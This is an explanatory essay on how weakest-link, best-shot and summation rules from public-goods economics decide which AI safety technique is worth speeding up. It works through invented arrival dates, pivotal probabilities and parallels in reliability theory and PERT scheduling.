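# Weakest-link and best-shot structures in AI safety research: when speeding up one technique helps

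## The question and the terms it uses

A public good is something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a stable climate. Economists distinguish public goods by how separate contributions combine. The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as the strength of a chain depends on its weakest link, while the supply of a best-shot good depends only on the largest. The distinction also bears on AI safety research. A safety technique is any method meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, such as a way of training it, a tool for inspecting its internal workings, or a monitor that checks its output. Researchers are developing many of these techniques at once, and some will be ready years before others. Whether speeding up one technique helps depends on whether safety needs all of them, any one of them, or some combination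 in between.

### An example with fixed dates

Suppose a field is working on three techniques, A, B and C, and progress on one doesn't help the others. Suppose also that everyone knows each technique's arrival date, the date at which it works well enough to do its part. In this invented example, A arrives at the end of 2027, B at the end of 2029 and C at the end of 2032.

A speed-up is the amount of time by which extra work brings an arrival date forward. If safety needs all three, it arrives when C does, at the end of 2032. A six-month speed-up of A doesn't change that date, because C still isn't ready. Only a speed-up of C makes safety arrive sooner, and by at most three years. Beyond that, C is ready before B, and safety arrives when B does.

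If any one technique suffices, safety arrives when A is ready, at the end of 2027, and each month saved on A brings it a month sooner. Speeding up B changes that date only if it saves more than two years, and speeding up C only if it saves more than five.

Some arrangements fall between weakest-link and best-shot. Safety might need B and either A or C, perhaps because A and C are two ways of doing the same job. A will have done that job by the end of 2027, so after that only B is still needed.

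| What safety needs | When safety arrives | Technique whose speed-up counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | end of 2032 | C | three years, after which B sets the date |
| Any one of them | end of 2027 | A | none |
| B, and either A or C | end of 2029 | B | two years, after which A sets the date |

Technique C has the same difficulties and arrival date in every row. In the top row, it is the only technique worth speeding up, while in the other two, speeding it up by a year has no benefit.

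The top row is a weakest-link structure, in which safety needs every component. The worst component determines the level of safety, and the last to arrive determines when safety is achieved. The middle row is a best-shot structure, in which any one component is enough, so safety is achieved when the first one arrives. The bottom row is a mixed structure, in which safety needs several things, some of which can come from more than one source.

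### Public goods and aggregation rules

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rivalrous. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) defines a good as excludable if suppliers can restrict it to particular consumers, and as rivalrous if enjoying it uses it up. A public good is neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the other combinations: an oil reserve is both rivalrous and excludable, a satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous, and ocean fish stocks are rivalrous but not excludable.

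Knowledge about AI safety is close to a public good. Blomquist and colleagues write that an advance in interpretability may be protected as intellectual property for a while but eventually influences practice across the field. But the computing power, money and specialist staff that produce this knowledge are ordinary scarce goods. A research team that spends the year on A can't also spend it on C, so the choice between them matters.

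An aggregation rule is the function that turns separate contributions into one overall level of a good. Economists also speak of a "technology of aggregation" or, as Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, do, of a "social composition function". Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the contributions and X for the total that society gets. The three standard rules are then:

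- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + …
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …)

If three contributors give 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, society gets 16 under summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. One more unit raises the summation result whoever gives it. It raises the weakest-link result only if it comes from the contributor who gave 2, and the best-shot result only if it comes from the one who gave 9.

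Economists traditionally assumed summation, until Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added the minimum and maximum rules. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city's defences. If builders work together on one wall and safety depends on its strength, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the minimum. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

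Summation is also the natural way to think about research, since it makes every useful contribution count. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "the more total safety research done the better" if failures of safety are continuous, so that slightly less safety means slightly more harm. But if safety has a threshold that only a complete set of techniques can cross, more work on a technique that is already good enough adds to the total of research without improving safety.

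### Why the minimum turns into a maximum

Under a weakest-link structure, the overall level of safety is the minimum of the separate levels, but the date of safety is the maximum (latest) of the separate dates. Under a best-shot structure, the overall level is the maximum of the separate levels, and the date is the minimum (earliest) of the separate dates.

The reason is simple once levels and dates are on the page together. Let qᵢ(t) be the level that technique i has reached by date t, and let q* be the level at which a technique does its part. The arrival date tᵢ is the first date at which qᵢ(t) is at least q*. Assume that techniques do not get worse once they have arrived. In a weakest-link structure the overall level is the smallest of the qᵢ(t), and the smallest reaches q* only when all of them have. That happens on the latest of the arrival dates:

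T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃)

In a best-shot structure the overall level is the largest of the qᵢ(t), which reaches q* as soon as one technique does:

T = min(t₁, t₂, t₃)

The blog post *A model of strong link science and peer review*, which uses "strong-link" to mean best-shot, gives two sporting examples that show how easily the two scales get mixed up. A javelin competition is best-shot because only the longest throw is recorded. A team obstacle course is weakest-link because the team does not finish until its weakest member crosses the line. The result in both is a maximum: the longest distance in the javelin and the longest finishing time in the obstacle course.

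The terms reverse a second time when people talk about disaster instead of safety. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Best-shot safety goes with conjunctive disaster, because harm occurs only if every technique fails and so is no more likely than the failure of the most dependable one. Weakest-link safety goes with disjunctive disaster, which is at least as likely as the failure of the least dependable technique. In the entry's examples, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true, while the AI researcher Nate Soares models it as a set of conditions any one of which would be enough. Both models describe how a catastrophe might come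 about, which is broader than how techniques combine, so neither can be used to decide which row of the table is right.

### Actors, safeguards and research programmes

Writers on AI safety apply these rules to different things, so a claim that "safety is a weakest-link problem" means little until the reader knows what the links are.

They may be actors, such as states or companies. This sense is the closest to the economics, and for de Neufville a basic question about any collective problem with AI is whether the outcome depends mainly on one actor or needs something from many. Blomquist and colleagues find uses for all three rules. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem because it could endanger everyone wherever it happens, much as an outbreak in one country can cross borders. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, would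 be best-shot, since others could adopt it once it was found. Their example of summation is the joint development of standards for assessing safety. This example fits its rule least well, because they worry there about developers moving to places with lighter regulation, and a single lax jurisdiction might be enough for that.

The links may instead be safeguards on one AI system. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that safety holds even if some of them fail. If each safeguard could prevent a given harm alone, the arrangement is best-shot. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describes a system that combines several models,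 where "if one of them is good, you're in good shape". The speaker also discusses guarantees that hold when a majority of the models are good, a more demanding requirement. Redundancy helps less when one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Safeguards against different dangers are not redundant. A filter that blocks questions about weapons does not stop a model from deceiving its developers, so a system that faces both dangers needs a safeguard against each.

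*Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, argues that reliable individual systems are not enough to make the world safe, because developers or nations pursuing their own interests can together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

Finally, the links may be research programmes, each with its own arrival date. The example of A, B and C uses this sense, which is the one that determines which research is worth speeding up.

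The same problem can have different structures in these different senses. Formal verification is best-shot among research groups, since one group needs to find the method, but it may be weakest-link among developers, since every developer of dangerous systems has to use it. Defence in depth can also involve both structures. Once a system is running, any one of its safeguards may be enough to stop a particular accident, which is best-shot. But if the developer considers no single safeguard dependable enough and refuses to deploy the system until three are in place, the research programmes behind those three form a weakest-link structure, and the slowest determines when the system is deployed.

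Dung and Mai describe a shift in how researchers approach the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Researchers traditionally hoped to solve it with one extremely dependable technique, an approach Dung and Mai call the unitary model. If several candidates could each turn out to be that technique, the unitary model makes research a best-shot contest. Dung and Mai think defence in depth has become the more prominent view. They prefer it because they doubt that any single technique can provide the very high level of safety that catastrophic risks require.

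### The main families of technique

Most of the techniques in this debate belong to a few families. One is learning from feedback, which means training a model on judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgments, while in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system makes them based on written principles.

Scalable oversight is a group of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

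Interpretability is the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour. Some of its methods also change that behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal patterns that correspond to a concept such as honesty.

Monitoring means checking what a system does while it operates, to catch or limit harm. Dung and Mai place it under "backward alignment", the measures that reduce harm even if training has left a system imperfectly aligned.

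In a non-agentic design, the AI system does not pursue goals. The best-known proposal, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not act in the world.

These families are at very different stages. RLHF is already a standard part of training, while Scientist AI is a proposal for a new kind of system. They also differ in their safety tax, the money, time or performance that developers give up to make a system safe. A technique can work in the laboratory and still protect no one because developers will not accept that loss, so its arrival date depends on adoption as well as the science.

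### Months saved on a technique and months saved on safety

A researcher choosing a project, or a funder choosing a grant, can often make a reasonable guess at how far the work would speed up one technique, but the benefit to safety can be smaller than that speedup. In the example, suppose a funder makes three equal grants, and each brings a different one of the three techniques forward by six months. The grant reports will add up to eighteen months saved. Safety arrives only six months earlier, whichever row of the table is true, and in each row two of the three grants contributed nothing to that.

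The guess also has to account for what would have happened without the grant. *When is AI safety research harmful* suggests that highly theoretical work might not happen otherwise, while empirical work is more likely to happen anyway. A project that another laboratory would have finished in the same month has a speed-up of zero, however good it is.

The example's result is less stark in practice because nobody knows real arrival dates in advance. Each technique has some chance, called its pivotal probability, of being the one whose arrival completes what safety needs. A technique that looks irrelevant on the most likely dates may still have a fair chance of being pivotal. The funder's problem is then to choose a portfolio, the set of techniques that a funder, a developer or the whole field pursues together.

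Even when the dates are uncertain, a funder still needs to know which structure applies, because the two pure structures favour opposite choices. A funder who thinks safety needs every technique will back C, the one expected last, while a funder who thinks any one technique is enough will back A, the one expected first. If either is wrong about the structure, and the dates are close to those in the example, the grant will improve a technique without achieving safety any sooner.

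## Public-goods theory and its tests

Economists developed the weakest-link and best-shot rules to study people who decide separately how much to give to something they all share. They worked out how contributions combine and predicted how much people would choose to give. The arithmetic for combining contributions also holds for safety techniques, but the predictions are harder to transfer because techniques don't make choices.

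### The dikes of Anarchia

Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule with a story about an island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant owns a stretch of coast and decides how high a dike to build on it. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. The blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) explains why Hirshleifer expected this to end well. An islander whose neighbours have all built high dikes can save effort by building a low one, but he then floods his own land along with theirs, so he builds high too. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing, but on Anarchia a free rider leaves himself worse off.

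Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a two-person weakest-link example from a textbook. Contributing costs each person 1, and if both contribute, each receives a benefit of 2. The table shows each person's net payoff. Its right-hand column uses the same costs and benefits for a best-shot good, where one contribution is enough to benefit both.

| | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
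|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one contributes | −1 for the contributor, 0 for the other | 1 for the contributor, 2 for the other |
| Neither contributes | 0 each | 0 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The weakest-link game has three equilibria, in which both people contribute, neither does, or each decides by tossing a coin. In the best-shot game, it is an equilibrium for exactly one person to contribute, and each would prefer it to be the other.

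If the cost of contributing rises from 1 to 3, nobody contributes in the best-shot game, because 3 is more than either person's own benefit, although a single contribution would bring the two of them benefits worth 4. Nobody contributes in the weakest-link game either, but there it is the right decision, since they would have to spend 6 to get 4. Underprovision tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule because each person bears part of the cost and gets part of the benefit, so if people are alike, whatever is worth doing for the group is worth doing for each of them. Under the best-shot rule, one person bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer therefore expect free riding to be least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods. Hirshleifer also used the idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's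 survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

In 1985 Hirshleifer published a correction to his diagram of the weakest-link case, in which he had given the two people's preferences the wrong shape. In the corrected version, each person matches the other's contribution only up to the level he would choose for himself, so the two can reach only the lower of their preferred levels. The original argument still holds, but because the efficient level lies between the two preferred levels, some underprovision remains unless both people want the same amount.

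Brooks objects, more basically, that an islander can build a dike around his own plot. On a square island with two owners, each has to build the equivalent of two sides to protect the shore. An owner who doesn't trust his neighbour can add a third side across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour does, but this costs him half as much again. If the neighbour then completes his own enclosure using the existing middle wall, the two have built five sides when four would have been enough.

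The objection matters beyond dikes, because a component may look indispensable when it is only the best of several ways to do a job. For example, a developer without a usable interpretability tool might restrict what its system can do, though this would make the system less useful. If that is an acceptable substitute, the structure is mixed rather than weakest-link.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

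Many goods lie between the pure cases. In his correction Hirshleifer gives a formula for those between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add them up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The amount of a public good that society gets can be modeled as a weighted sum of individual contributions. If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With contributions of 2, 5 and 9 and weights of 1, ½ and ¼, society gets 6.75, compared with 2 under the weakest-link rule and 16 under summation.

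Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that extends to best-shot goods as well:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here the g's are the contributions, the β's are weights, and G is the amount of the good. The parameter ρ (rho) controls how easily one contribution can substitute for another. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the ease of substitution is the same at every level of contribution. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, G approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, G approaches the largest. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum.

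The next table gives the results for contributions of 2, 5 and 9. Each has a weight of one third, so the result at ρ = 1 is a third of their sum.

| ρ | Type of good | G | Gain if the lowest contributor gives one more unit | Gain if the highest contributor gives one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | weaker-link | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 1 | summation | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
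| 2 | better-shot | 6.06 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| towards ∞ | best-shot | 9 | 0 | 1 |

In a weaker-link good, low contributions matter most but high ones still add something, while the reverse is true of a better-shot good. A funder therefore doesn't have to believe in a pure weakest-link structure to concentrate on the component furthest behind. At ρ = −1, an extra unit for that component is already worth more than eighteen times as much as an extra unit for the component furthest ahead.

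Under the pure weakest-link rule, any common height of dike on Anarchia can be an equilibrium, from zero up to the lowest height that any islander would choose for himself. Hirshleifer thought people would settle on the highest of these, since everyone prefers it. Cornes and Hartley show that the intermediate, weaker-link games have only one equilibrium, given standard assumptions about preferences. They find that as ρ falls towards minus infinity, this equilibrium approaches one of the many weakest-link equilibria, but typically not the one that everyone prefers.

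It can be hard to tell in advance which rule a real good follows. *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics* (Sandler, 2006) applies the rules to sharing the costs of alliances, counter-terrorism and limiting the spread of weapons. *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function* (Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy, 2014) tested whether the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had turned NATO's defence from a summation good into a best-shot good supplied by the United States, and found no such change in data for 1970 to 1990. The result is a reason to be careful about assigning AI safety to a type by analogy, since a new technology that one country could supply for everyone might seem an obvious best-shot good.

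### Whose costs and benefits decide the outcome

Varian's model was designed for computer systems whose reliability depends on several programmers and administrators. Agent i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The combined effort F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the separate efforts. The probability that the system works, P(F), rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent's expected payoff is:

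P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

An agent whose own effort determines F will add effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. The reliability an agent wants therefore depends on its ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ. Varian finds that under both summation and best-shot, the agent with the highest ratio does all the work and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system can be, because nobody gains by doing more than that agent does.

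An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose effort x gives a system reliability P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and each unit of effort costs the agent who supplies it 1. A working system is worth 10 to agent A and 2 to agent B. Acting alone, A would choose a reliability of 90% and B would choose 50%. Under summation or best-shot they get 90%, close to the 92% that would be best for them together. Under the weakest-link rule they get at most 50%, although 83% would be best.

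In this example underprovision is far worse under the weakest-link rule, the opposite of what Hirshleifer led economists to expect. His result depends on people being alike. Varian confirms that with identical agents, the best weakest-link equilibrium is the social optimum for any group size, while the summation equilibrium falls further below the optimum as the group grows. When agents differ, a larger group tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because the agent with the highest costs determines the outcome and each new agent may have higher costs than anyone already there. Under summation the agent with the lowest costs determines the outcome, so a larger group makes the system more reliable.

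### Experiments with people

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules in the laboratory. The results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when people contributed in sequence, but people who made sealed bids simultaneously made only "some partial progress toward the theoretical ideal".

Varian's model explains at least part of this difference. If two people contribute to a weakest-link good in turn, the first knows that the second will match any contribution up to the second's own preferred level. The first therefore has no reason to start low, and only the best equilibrium remains. If they choose simultaneously, each has to guess what the other will do. In the two-person game in the first table, contributing is worthwhile only if the other person is more than 50% likely to contribute too.

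In a larger group, each person can be less confident that everyone else will contribute. Suppose the costs and benefits stay the same, the good is provided only if everyone contributes, and each person independently has a 90% chance of doing so. In a group of two, the chance that everyone else contributes is 90%. In a group of eight it is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and contributing is no longer worthwhile, even though each person is as reliable and values the good as much as before.

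The experimental results roughly fit this pattern. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt note that two-player games, including Harrison and Hirshleifer's, confirmed Hirshleifer's prediction that the outcome would be efficient. But *Flooding and the weak link game* reports that many later experiments have shown people usually end up at a worse outcome, and Cornes and Hartley likewise write that the evidence has not supported the idea that people settle on the equilibrium they all prefer. Hirshleifer seems to have been right about the incentive to free-ride but too optimistic about how easily people would trust one another to contribute.

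It also matters whether people know how much is enough. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which people had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty made no difference to what they gave under summation, but it was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because the others can't make up for one person who guesses too low. Non-binding pledges made success more likely under both rules, especially the weakest-link rule. AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows exactly how safe an advanced system has to be. The result for pledges gives some reason to think that public commitments could help even when no one can enforce them, though competing companies have stronger reasons to break a pledge than laboratory volunteers do.

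### Applications to AI

The research group AI Impacts (2016) made an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI, using the economist Scott Barrett's five types of global public good. Three correspond to summation, weakest-link and best-shot (which Barrett calls "single best effort"). The other two are mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they have to do the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for measuring time.

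AI Impacts divides the goal of safe and broadly beneficial superintelligence into parts. It classes the technical problems, including giving a system the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort, like defending the Earth against asteroids. One country could solve them for everyone and would often have reason to do so. Preventing the country that builds the system from keeping the benefits for itself is a matter of mutual restraint, which AI Impacts thinks is harder to achieve.

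The asteroid comparison and the prediction that free riding is worst for best-shot goods can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A country will act alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as it may with an asteroid. If no country's benefit exceeds the cost, everyone may wait. Which case applies to AI safety research depends on its cost, and AI Impacts says a serious attempt is likely only if countries are not racing each other. The post assumes that governments lead AI development, but companies led it when the post was written and still do.

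"Single best effort" describes only how countries' efforts combine. One country may be able to solve the problem for everyone even if its own research has a weakest-link structure, in which interpretability, scalable oversight and monitoring are all required.

### Safety that depends on the least careful developer

Once a technique exists, each developer still has to adopt it. If a serious accident at any one company could harm everyone, Varian's weakest-link result applies, and safety depends on the developer that gains least from a safe outcome relative to its cost of care. Careful developers can't wall themselves off as Brooks's islander did, because securing their own systems doesn't protect them from accidents at other companies. Each new company able to build dangerous systems may also be less careful than all the existing ones.

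An islander who builds a low dike floods with everyone else, but an AI developer that skimps on safety may reach the market first. Suppose that in the two-person weakest-link game, a player who doesn't contribute while the other does gains 1.5 from the head start. Contributing yields only 1, so mutual contribution is no longer an equilibrium. De Neufville similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Trust can solve a coordination problem, but in a race the payoffs have to change unless developers are willing to bear the safety tax anyway.

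Liability law can change agents' incentives, but which law works depends on the aggregation rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes a failure compensates the others, whether or not they were careless. In Varian's model, this works under summation, where one agent should do all the work. The agent who receives compensation has no reason to make an effort, but none is needed. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is needed, so fully compensating one party can undermine the whole system. Varian shows that a negligence rule works better in this case. A court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall below it have to pay. The standard also gives everyone the same equilibrium to aim for, out of the many possible. In Barrett's classification, too, weakest-link goods need international cooperation to set universal minimum standards.

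De Neufville looks at regulation, private markets and self-organisation among developers, and concludes that none of them can solve every collective problem with AI. For instance, a minimum standard helps a lot against a danger that depends on the least careful developer, but does much less to produce a research breakthrough, which needs money and talent in at least one place.

### From contributors to techniques

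*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) applies the weakest-link rule beyond human behaviour, to power grids, oil pipelines and computer security, where the failure of one component may disable a whole network. In another paper, Kovenock and Roberson illustrate such a network with the IRA's statement, after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, that she would have to be lucky every time and the IRA only once. AI safeguards that each cover a different danger are in the same position, because someone trying to misuse the system needs to find only one gap.

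The parts in these cases have no interests of their own, but the minimum, the maximum and the formulas between them still apply unchanged. If one developer owns and pays for all the techniques, the results about free riding don't apply. The developer faces the problem Varian solves for society as a whole. Under a weakest-link structure, it should bring every technique to the same level and weigh the value of a safer system against the combined cost of improving them all. Under a best-shot structure, it should spend all its money on the cheapest technique, provided it knows which one that is. If it doesn't know, spreading the money can make sense because of the probabilities involved, not because of free riding.

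Strategic behaviour returns when different organisations develop different techniques. Suppose one laboratory works on interpretability, another on monitoring, and safety needs both. Each has reason to finish only if it expects the other to finish, so both may turn to something else even though both want the result. If either technique would be enough, each may wait for the other to do the work. Published research should make the weakest-link problem easier, since laboratories that can see each other's progress are closer to Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential players than to their sealed bidders. The models also leave out other reasons many researchers have to continue, such as curiosity, reputation, or a commercial use for the technique.

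A funder who supports both laboratories can remove most of the strategic problem by paying each to finish, but must still decide which technique to speed up first.

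## What speeding up one technique is worth

A funder who doesn't know when techniques will arrive can still assign probabilities to the dates. In an invented example with two techniques, A is equally likely to arrive at the end of 2028, 2030 or 2032, and B at the end of 2029, 2031 or 2033. The dates are independent, so there are nine equally likely combinations. The table shows which technique arrives last in each, and by how much.

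| | B in 2029 | B in 2031 | B in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 2028 | B, by 1 year | B, by 3 years | B, by 5 years |
| A in 2030 | A, by 1 year | B, by 1 year | B, by 3 years |
| A in 2032 | A, by 3 years | A, by 1 year | B, by 1 year |

B arrives last in six of the nine combinations, so its chance of being last is 2/3. Suppose a grant would bring B forward by six months, whatever its date. If safety needs both techniques, the grant brings safety forward by six months in those six combinations and makes no difference in the other three, for an average gain of four months. If either technique is enough, the grant helps only in the three combinations where B arrives first, for an average gain of two months. Bringing A forward by six months instead would gain an average of two months if safety needs both techniques and four if either is enough.

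Unlike in the example with fixed dates, the technique expected first therefore keeps some value even when safety needs both.

### The general result

Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ be the uncertain arrival dates of n techniques, and let T again be the date safety arrives, which is the latest of these dates in a weakest-link structure and the earliest in a best-shot structure. Now suppose technique i arrives a short time s earlier and the other dates stay the same.

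Under a weakest-link structure, safety arrives s sooner if technique i would have been last by at least s. If technique i would not have been last, nothing changes. If it would have been last by less than s, the gain is smaller than s, but when s is short this happens so rarely that it hardly affects the average. Under a best-shot structure, safety arrives s sooner if technique i would have been first anyway. Otherwise nothing changes, unless it was so close behind the leader that the speed-up lets it overtake, which is again rare when s is short. In both cases:

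expected gain ≈ s × P(Tᵢ = T)

P(Tᵢ = T) is the pivotal probability of technique i. For A and B, the formula is exact for a six-month speed-up because the possible dates are at least a year apart, so six months never changes the order.

The pivotal probabilities add up to one because, if there are no ties, safety always arrives on the same date as exactly one technique. If every technique arrived a month sooner, safety would also arrive exactly a month sooner, and each technique's pivotal probability is its share of that month. If safety needs ten techniques and each is equally likely to be last, a month saved on one of them brings safety forward by about three days on average.

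Independence makes the probabilities easier to calculate, but the result doesn't depend on it. For example, if a shortage of computing power delayed A and B equally, safety would arrive later, but the order of A and B and their pivotal probabilities would stay the same.

### The same result in reliability theory and project scheduling

Reliability engineers reached this result by asking which component of a machine to improve. Huseby and Dahl's University of Oslo lecture notes, *STK3405*, define a component as critical if the system works when the component works and fails when it fails. Birnbaum's measure of importance is the probability that a component is critical at a given time. The related Barlow-Proschan measure covers the whole life of the system and is the probability that a component fails at the same moment as the system.

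Huseby and Dahl prove that the Barlow-Proschan measures of all the components add up to one. Their components start out working and eventually fail, while safety techniques start out missing and eventually arrive. The proof still applies because safety can arrive only at the moment one of the techniques does, just as a system can fail only at the moment one of its components does. Barlow and Proschan (1975), in *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, recommended their measure for the same purpose as here, to help identify which components deserve more urgent attention while a system is still under development.

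Huseby and Dahl also connect the two measures with a formula that is useful when dates can fall anywhere on the calendar. Let fᵢ(t) be the probability density of technique i's arrival date, and let cᵢ(t) be the chance that technique i is critical at date t. If the dates are independent, the pivotal probability is:

P(Tᵢ = T) = ∫ cᵢ(t) fᵢ(t) dt

Under a weakest-link structure, cᵢ(t) is the chance that all the other techniques have arrived by t. Under a best-shot structure, it is the chance that none of them has.

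Project planners call the pivotal probability the "criticality index". The term comes from work on PERT, a method for scheduling large projects that represents a project as a network of activities, some of which have to finish before others can start. The longest path through the network is called the critical path, and it determines how long the project takes. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) objected to the usual practice of replacing each uncertain duration with its average and then looking for one critical path, because any of several paths could turn out to be the longest. He proposed giving each activity a criticality index, the probability that it lies on the longest path. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* describes how to calculate the index directly, by finding the probability that each path is the longest and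 then considering the paths that contain the activity.

Van Slyke simulated each of his example networks 10,000 times. In one network, an activity off the official critical path was on the longest path in 72% of the runs. The official critical path was the longest in only 27%, so a planner who watched only that path would usually have been watching the wrong activities.

Averages also make the finishing date look too early. On average A arrives at the end of 2030 and B at the end of 2031, so a plan based on averages would expect both by the end of 2031. But the average date when both are ready is late July 2032, almost seven months later, because an early arrival of one technique can't make up for a late arrival of the other. The error grows with the number of techniques. Van Slyke simulated parallel activities that each took 10 units of time on average, and found that finishing two took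 10.55 units on average and finishing ten took 11.65. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* reports the same two faults in standard PERT calculations, finishing dates that are too optimistic and critical paths that are wrong. If either technique is enough, averages make the date look too late. The plan would expect safety at the end of 2030, but on average the earlier of A and B is ready in June of that year.

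These methods depend on estimates of the dates. Van Slyke admits that the people who supply such estimates in research projects may be guessing about something nobody has ever tried. He ran the same network with three different shapes of probability distribution, and the same activities had high criticality indices each time, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three versions used the same estimates of the shortest, longest and most likely durations. If those estimates are badly wrong, the pivotal probabilities will be too.

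### Larger speed-ups

Pivotal probabilities change when a speed-up is large enough to change the order in which the techniques arrive. The next table gives the average gain in months from speeding up B by different amounts.

| Speed-up of B | Gain if safety needs both | Gain if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 |
| 2 years | 12 | 12 |
| 3 years | 16 | 20 |

If safety needs both techniques, the first year saved on B brings safety forward by eight months on average, and the second and third by four months each. The gain shrinks because in three of the six combinations where B is last, it is only a year behind A, so speeding it up by more than a year doesn't help. Even if B were ready today, the average gain would be less than nineteen months.

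If either technique is enough, the pattern reverses. The first year saved on B makes safety arrive four months sooner, and the next two years saved gain eight months each. Where B trails A by a year, the first year of speed-up only lets B catch up, and each further month saved brings safety a month closer. A technique that is far behind might need years of work before safety arrives any sooner.

Large speed-ups therefore have diminishing returns under a weakest-link structure and increasing returns under a best-shot structure. This affects how a funder should divide a budget. Suppose the funder can buy two years of speed-up in total and split them between A and B in any way.

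| Speed-up of A | Speed-up of B | Gain in months if safety needs both | Gain in months if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 5.3 | 18.7 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 12 | 12 |
| none | 2 years | 12 | 12 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 14 | 10 |

If safety needs both, the best division is six months for A and eighteen for B, because this gives them the same set of possible dates and makes each equally likely to be last. Spreading effort well means working on whichever technique is most likely to be last until another becomes just as likely, even if the techniques end up with different amounts.

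The division that is best if safety needs both techniques is the worst if either is enough, because the two gains in each row always add up to 24 months. The earlier and later dates have the same total as A's and B's dates, and two years of speed-up reduce that total by two years however the funder divides them. Whatever increases one gain therefore reduces the other. This exact trade-off holds only for two techniques, but with more, the weakest-link structure still favours spreading the speed-up and the best-shot structure still favours concentrating it.

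### Techniques that may never work

If safety needs every technique and one of them might never work, the average date of safety is infinite, so it makes more sense to ask how likely safety is. Suppose three techniques have independent chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 of working. The chance that all three work is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.99. The table shows how much the overall chance rises if research adds 0.1 to the chance that one technique works.

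| Technique improved | Safety needs all three | Any two are enough | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| From 0.9 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Overall chance beforehand | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

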